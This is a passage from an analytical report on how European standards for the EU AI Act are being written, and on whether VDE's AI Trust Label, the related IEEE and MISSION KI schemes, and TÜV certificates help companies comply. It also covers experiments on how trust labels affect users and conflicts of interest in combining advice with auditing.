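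Deussen gave a more mixed account in 2024. He said that civil society groups, universities, IT companies, consultancies and medical device makers dominated the discussion, and he appealed to other industries to join. As a Microsoft employee, he was not a neutral observer, but his account suggests that the imbalance is not simply between business and everyone else.

EU-funded organisations also represent smaller companies, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality and risk management, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly just follows the work. The organisations' EU grants cover all their standardisation work, not only AI, and average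 from €366,000 a year for the trade unions' confederation to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such groups to take part.

The criticism of secrecy is harder to answer. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the organisations involved, and their online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs the expert. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for agendas, minutes and affiliations, the responsible Commission department replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. However, five officials in one of the department's units have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform.

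In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission also argued that this ruling did not extend to drafts and minutes, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not taken a position on such documents.

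Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. She found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. However, she encouraged it to press CEN and CENELEC for more transparency and made several suggestions. The decision does not itself make the minutes or the list of affiliations public.

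The measures against delay could also postpone corrections to the standards. CEN and CENELEC point out that the working groups still see the small expert group's drafts and that anyone can still comment in the public enquiry. But if they skip the formal vote, they will address those comments only in the next version of the standard. The first version might therefore be published and cited with a serious gap that a consumer group had already reported.

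Companies, by contrast, worry that the standards will be too long and detailed. Deussen called for standards that companies could implement with reasonable effort and cost. The Commission, however, wants clear requirements and reproducible tests, which tend to require more detail. A more basic problem is that these tests must first be developed. Susanne Kuch of the accreditation body DAkkS said at the same webinar that there were hardly any scientifically sound methods for testing AI models, and that both metrics and good reference data were missing.

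In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation in general. It is meant to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal comes too late to change how JTC 21 writes the first set of AI standards.

### Did VDE's label work feed into the standards?

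VDE's 2022 statement is plausible in a weak sense. Hallensleben knew the label project well and could draw on it at JTC 21, and any German expert could propose similar ideas through the joint committee. But there is no public sign that JTC 21 used VDE SPEC 90012 in a draft.

Its influence would most likely appear in the trustworthiness framework, because that draft covers subjects such as transparency, human oversight and robustness. Deussen's 2024 overview named ISO and IEC standards as models for several drafts, but no VDE document as a model for this or any other draft. Hallensleben did not mention VDE SPEC 90012 in his slides either. It may still have had some influence, since the slides were brief and JTC 21's working documents are confidential. VDE could settle the question by identifying its proposals and the clauses that resulted from them.

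VDE SPEC 90012 has one advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 in that it assesses a product. But its grading system would have been difficult to adopt, because it sets no minimum grade and its averages can hide a complete failure on one point. Individual indicators, such as the one on the origin of data, would be easier to turn into requirements. Even then, a similar clause in a European standard would not prove that VDE was the source, because the Act itself requires providers to document where their data came from.

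DKE has also published an application rule, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, on developing trustworthy autonomous and cognitive systems. Like VDE SPEC 90012, it gives no presumption of conformity, because it is a national document, not a European standard written at the Commission's request. The contents of either document could give that presumption only if JTC 21 included them in a European standard and the Commission then cited that standard.

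## How does VDE present the label to companies preparing for the AI Act, and does the claim hold?

Since 2022 VDE has told companies that the AI Trust Label would help them implement the AI Act. This is true of some of the paperwork, because a company that prepares for a VDE rating collects records that it can reuse in its technical documentation. The company must still go through the whole conformity assessment, where the rating has no legal weight. The label does not seem to have reached the market. As of 2026, VDE offers companies advice on the Act, a newer quality standard for low-risk systems, and audits by a company that it founded with the German state of Hesse.

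### A label promised for 2023

On 10 October 2022 VDE agreed to work with Confiance.ai, a French consortium that develops methods for using AI in critical products. Airbus, Renault and Thales took part on the French side, and Bosch, Siemens and SAP on the German side. According to VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), the partners wanted a joint label by 2023 that would make European industry more competitive and the Act easier to implement. Euro Security reported that they hoped to extend the label to the rest of Europe, where a future industrial alliance would promote it. Sebastian Hallensleben, then VDE's head of AI, was convinced that only products with the label would ultimately succeed, even worldwide.

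There is no sign that the joint label appeared in 2023. In July of that year, Hallensleben explained in a lecture how a company would obtain VDE's own label. The company would join an "AI Trust Alliance", sign a licence agreement and register its product. It could then evaluate the product in-house and declare that it complied with VDE SPEC 90012, or pay an approved certification institution to audit it. Qualifying products could carry the label and would appear in a database. The last slide described the alliance as "under construction".

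The slides also offered "concurrent conformity according to Art. 40/41 AI Act" for many products. Taken literally, this is wrong, because VDE SPEC 90012 is neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification. Hallensleben chaired JTC 21 and must have known this. He may have meant that one audit could check a product against both the future European standards and the label's criteria. That would save work, but only the European standards would give a presumption of conformity. A company that saw only the slide could easily have thought the label would give one too.

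Hallensleben was more careful at the DIN and DKE webinar in July 2024. He called the official standards the legally secure route to compliance and mentioned the alliance only as an option for companies seeking a competitive advantage. This better describes what a voluntary label can do, though a good VDE grade would not prove that a product exceeds the Act's requirements.

### From VDE's label to an IEEE draft

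In November 2024, the IEEE Standards Association (2024), the standards arm of a worldwide engineers' organisation, announced Joint Specification V1.0. It merges VDE SPEC 90012 with IEEE's CertifAIEd certification programme and the framework of Positive AI, a French industry initiative. The fourth partner was IRT SystemX, the research institute that coordinated Confiance.ai.

The joint specification gives separate grades for six principles: human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, and the system's effects on society and the environment.

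Two of these changes improve on VDE's five values. Human oversight, which VDE had treated as one criterion under accountability, now has its own grade. The environment is also graded separately from fairness, so a company should no longer be able to offset poor work on bias by using green electricity. But accountability lost its separate grade.

VDE said that the specification followed the "recommendations" of the AI Act and helped ensure that companies met the Act's requirements. But the Act's rules for high-risk systems are binding, and the announcement did not match the specification's criteria to particular articles. The label was still "upcoming", and VDE invited others to help develop it.

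The partners handed the text to IEEE, which is turning it into standard P8000.1. IEEE approved a modified project plan in September 2025, and the working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* dates the current project authorisation to 4 June 2026 and lists no published standard from the group.

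According to IEEE, the method now produces seven scores, with accountability restored, and covers high-risk and other systems. It is meant to become the basis for a rating service and a certification programme. Assessors can select criteria to suit a region's laws and values. This makes sense for a worldwide standard, but a score will be weak evidence that a system meets the EU's requirements unless the assessor chose the criteria with the AI Act in mind. Like VDE SPEC 90012, the finished standard would not by itself give a presumption of conformity.

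There is no public sign that the AI Trust Alliance ever issued a licence or that any product carries the label. VDE's 2026 overview of its AI work still presents VDE SPEC 90012 but mentions no alliance, product database or labelled product. Researchers who study such labels also seem to know little about this one. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) attribute an "AI Trust Standard and Label" from 2022 to the OECD, apparently confusing the OECD with VDE.

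### What VDE offers in 2026

The quality standard from MISSION KI, a German government initiative, is the closest thing to a successor. VDE developed it with the consultancy PwC Germany, the testing company TÜV AI.Lab, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and AIQ, the company that VDE founded with Hesse. The partners presented it in Berlin on 26 November 2025, together with an online testing portal. The IEEE Standards Association says that MISSION KI used Joint Specification V1.0, so some of the ideas behind VDE's label may survive in the new standard.

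The standard is voluntary and covers only systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes four steps:

1. The company describes the system's purpose, its data management and its limitations.
2. It analyses what harm could result if the system does not work as intended. This determines which requirements matter most.
3. It evaluates the system against criteria such as comprehensibility, fairness and reliability.
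4. A report shows how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve.

The second step corrects a weakness of VDE SPEC 90012, which treats a music recommender and a tumour detector alike. Companies can carry out the procedure themselves or hire VDE to guide them.

VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) says the standard helps companies address the AI Act's requirements "early and systematically". It also says that the Act currently imposes only transparency requirements on limited-risk systems, which leaves little to prepare for. Applying the standard would be more useful if a system later became high-risk. Suppose a company has a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and wants to extend it to recommend people for promotion. The new use would fall under employment in Annex III. The company would already have a description of its data and some analysis of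 possible harm, but it would have to redo that analysis for the new purpose and then meet all the high-risk requirements.

The company with the recruitment tool cannot use the MISSION KI standard because its product is high-risk. VDE sells such companies advice instead. Its flyer *AI advisory services* lists help with classifying systems, finding gaps in the documentation, setting up a quality management system and dealing with the notified body. VDE's 2026 overview describes a path to compliance "via harmonised standards", so for high-risk systems VDE recommends the official standards rather than its own rating.

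The AI Quality & Testing Hub (AIQ), which VDE and Hesse founded in December 2022, provides audits. According to VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026), it now has an AI Quality Testing Framework that covers the trustworthiness and security of all kinds of AI models. VDE also says that customers receive a "seal of quality", which is separate from the AI Trust Label. The announcement gives no pass marks or test results, so it is hard to tell how demanding the framework is. In December 2023, when VDE SPEC 90012 was already 20 months old, Hallensleben called the testing of AI products an unsolved problem and said that frameworks for setting clear requirements were lacking.

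In these descriptions VDE does not present itself or AIQ as a notified body under the AI Act. Its offer to help clients deal with the notified body suggests it expects to work on the applicant's side. Without a designation, neither VDE nor AIQ can issue the certificate that some providers need. The lack of a designation is little indication of whether they could qualify, because Germany had barely begun to designate anyone. In July 2026 TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, was still calling in its *KI-MIG* for efficient notification procedures.

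### What a company can reuse from a rating

Suppose that the company with the recruitment tool has completed a VDE rating and now starts on the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, under which the company could use its records as follows:

| Record from the rating | Use under the Act | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets on the training data | Description of the data in the technical documentation | Show that the data sufficiently represent the people who will apply |
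| Description of the system and its development | Description of the design and architecture | Add missing items and update the text when the tool changes |
| Testing strategy and metrics | Starting point for the test reports | Set thresholds in advance, repeat tests that had none, sign and date the reports |
| List of known risks | Starting point for risk management | Reduce the risks to an acceptable level, including those to fundamental rights |
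| Notes on the expertise that recruiters need | Material for the instructions and for human oversight | Check that a recruiter can override a ranking and stop the tool |
| The grades themselves | None | Complete the assessment, sign the declaration and register the tool |

A company with good records would save some time, especially on the first two rows. Nobody seems to have published a case of a company going through both procedures, so the size of the saving is unknown. It also depends on timing, because records from 2026 may describe a version of the tool that the company no longer sells in December 2027.

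A company that has already done a VDE rating should therefore reuse the material. A company that has not started on either the rating or the AI Act, and mainly wants to comply, would do better to start with Annex IV and the European standards, because it needs those documents anyway. It could then use VDE's indicators as an extra checklist.

For a product like the tumour detection software, the notified body may consider the records from a rating as it would any other evidence, and would probably find an outside audit more persuasive than a self-declaration. But it cannot accept a grade in place of its own assessment.

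A notified body could in principle hire AIQ to do some of the tests. Article 33 of the Act allows subcontracting if the provider agrees, the subcontractor meets the same requirements as the notified body, and the notified body takes full responsibility. An audit the manufacturer had already bought from AIQ would not count as subcontracted work.

### TÜV SÜD's certificate

The testing company TÜV SÜD, which helped write VDE SPEC 90012, introduced a different kind of voluntary certificate in November 2025. TÜV SÜD checks a product against the general technical requirements of the AI Act itself and reviews the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. This is more useful than a VDE grade to a company preparing for the Act, because the result shows directly where the product falls short of the law.

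TÜV SÜD's certificate may cover "some or all" of the requirements, so a buyer has to check its scope. It also predates the technical standards for high-risk systems, so TÜV SÜD had to interpret some of the Act's open wording itself. The company states that the certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to affix the CE marking. A notified body, even TÜV SÜD, would still have to make its own assessment.

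VDE's label would also face competition from a joint certification programme that the TÜV companies plan to start in 2027. They tested it with a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and the provider CoPilot Pflege, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. TÜV-Verband reports that 73% of people in a TÜV survey considered voluntary AI certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. The association has an interest in that result, but experiments also suggest that labels influence people.

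### How labels affect trust

De Almeida and colleagues ran three experiments with fictional AI systems and a fictional label for trustworthy AI. Participants rated their trust and their intention to use the system on scales from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, 128 people imagined applying to an employer that used an AI system to decide whom to interview. Those who saw the label rated their intention to use such systems 1.10 points higher than those who did not. The second experiment, with 232 people, compared no label, a simple label and a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The simple label raised the intention to use the system by 2.21 points and the detailed one by 2.46. Both samples were small, and the researchers recruited the participants, who were fairly young, through social media and direct messages.

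The third experiment is the most informative, because its 846 participants roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Trust in the system's competence averaged 5.06 with the detailed label and 4.27 without it, and intention to use the system averaged 4.04 with it and 3.40 without it. The label's effect did not differ significantly between high-stakes uses, such as job applications, and low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations. The researchers suggest that people may treat a label as a shortcut and assume that the certifier has dealt with the risks.

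The label also lowered competence ratings for unlabelled competitors. Participants who had first seen a labelled system rated the next, unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from those who had seen no label. This supports VDE's argument that a label could give companies a competitive advantage. It also means a good product could lose customers because its maker had not paid for certification.

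The effects may be smaller in real life. Participants never used the systems, and in the third experiment the researchers told them when a system had no label. The experiments also tested only seals that a system either has or lacks. A label graded from A to G might work differently, since a visible E could put people off.

### Could buyers mistake a grade for legal conformity?

Participants in the experiments trusted a labelled system more even though they had no evidence of how well it worked. It seems plausible that people would also wrongly assume that such a system was legal, although the experiments did not test this. For example, employers buying a recruitment tool might take an A for transparency to mean that the tool meets the Act's transparency requirements.

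VDE's comparison with the energy label could add to the confusion. EU law sets minimum efficiency requirements for many household appliances, so shoppers can generally assume that even the worst-rated fridge in a shop is legal to sell. VDE's scale has no such minimum, so a product rated G, or even C, might break the law.

EU law offers some protection, because Article 48 of the AI Act applies general EU rules that prohibit other marks likely to mislead people about what the CE marking means. VDE or IEEE could also state on any future label that it does not show conformity with the AI Act. The label should also show whether the company graded itself, because in Hallensleben's plan a self-declaration and an outside audit could lead to the same label.

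### Advising and auditing

VDE describes itself as the only organisation in the world that combines science, standardisation, testing, certification and consulting under one roof. This is convenient for customers but creates a conflict of interest. An organisation that both advises and certifies has a reason to pass products it helped to prepare and to avoid upsetting clients who buy its advice.

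AIQ has the same problem on a smaller scale. VDE's *Focus on the quality of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists training and consulting among its tasks, but VDE now advertises its audits as independent. Beate Mand, the deputy chair of VDE's executive board, also chairs AIQ's supervisory board. A company could therefore pay VDE to prepare its AI system and then pay AIQ to audit it.

There are some safeguards. AIQ is a separate company, co-founded by the state of Hesse. Hallensleben's plan for the label left outside audits to approved certification institutions. VDE also presents its MISSION KI service as consulting and documents the results jointly with the customer, so a careful buyer would not mistake the report for an independent audit. But the most direct safeguard would be a rule that stops AIQ from auditing a product on which VDE or AIQ has advised, and VDE's public descriptions of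 these services mention no such rule.

TÜV SÜD has the same conflict, since it offers training and gap assessments alongside its certificate. For voluntary schemes, buyers have to decide how much independence they want. If VDE or AIQ applied to become a notified body, the notifying authority would make that decision, because Article 31 prohibits consultancy that could compromise a notified body's judgement. VDE might then have to give up some of its advisory work or separate it much more clearly from its assessments.
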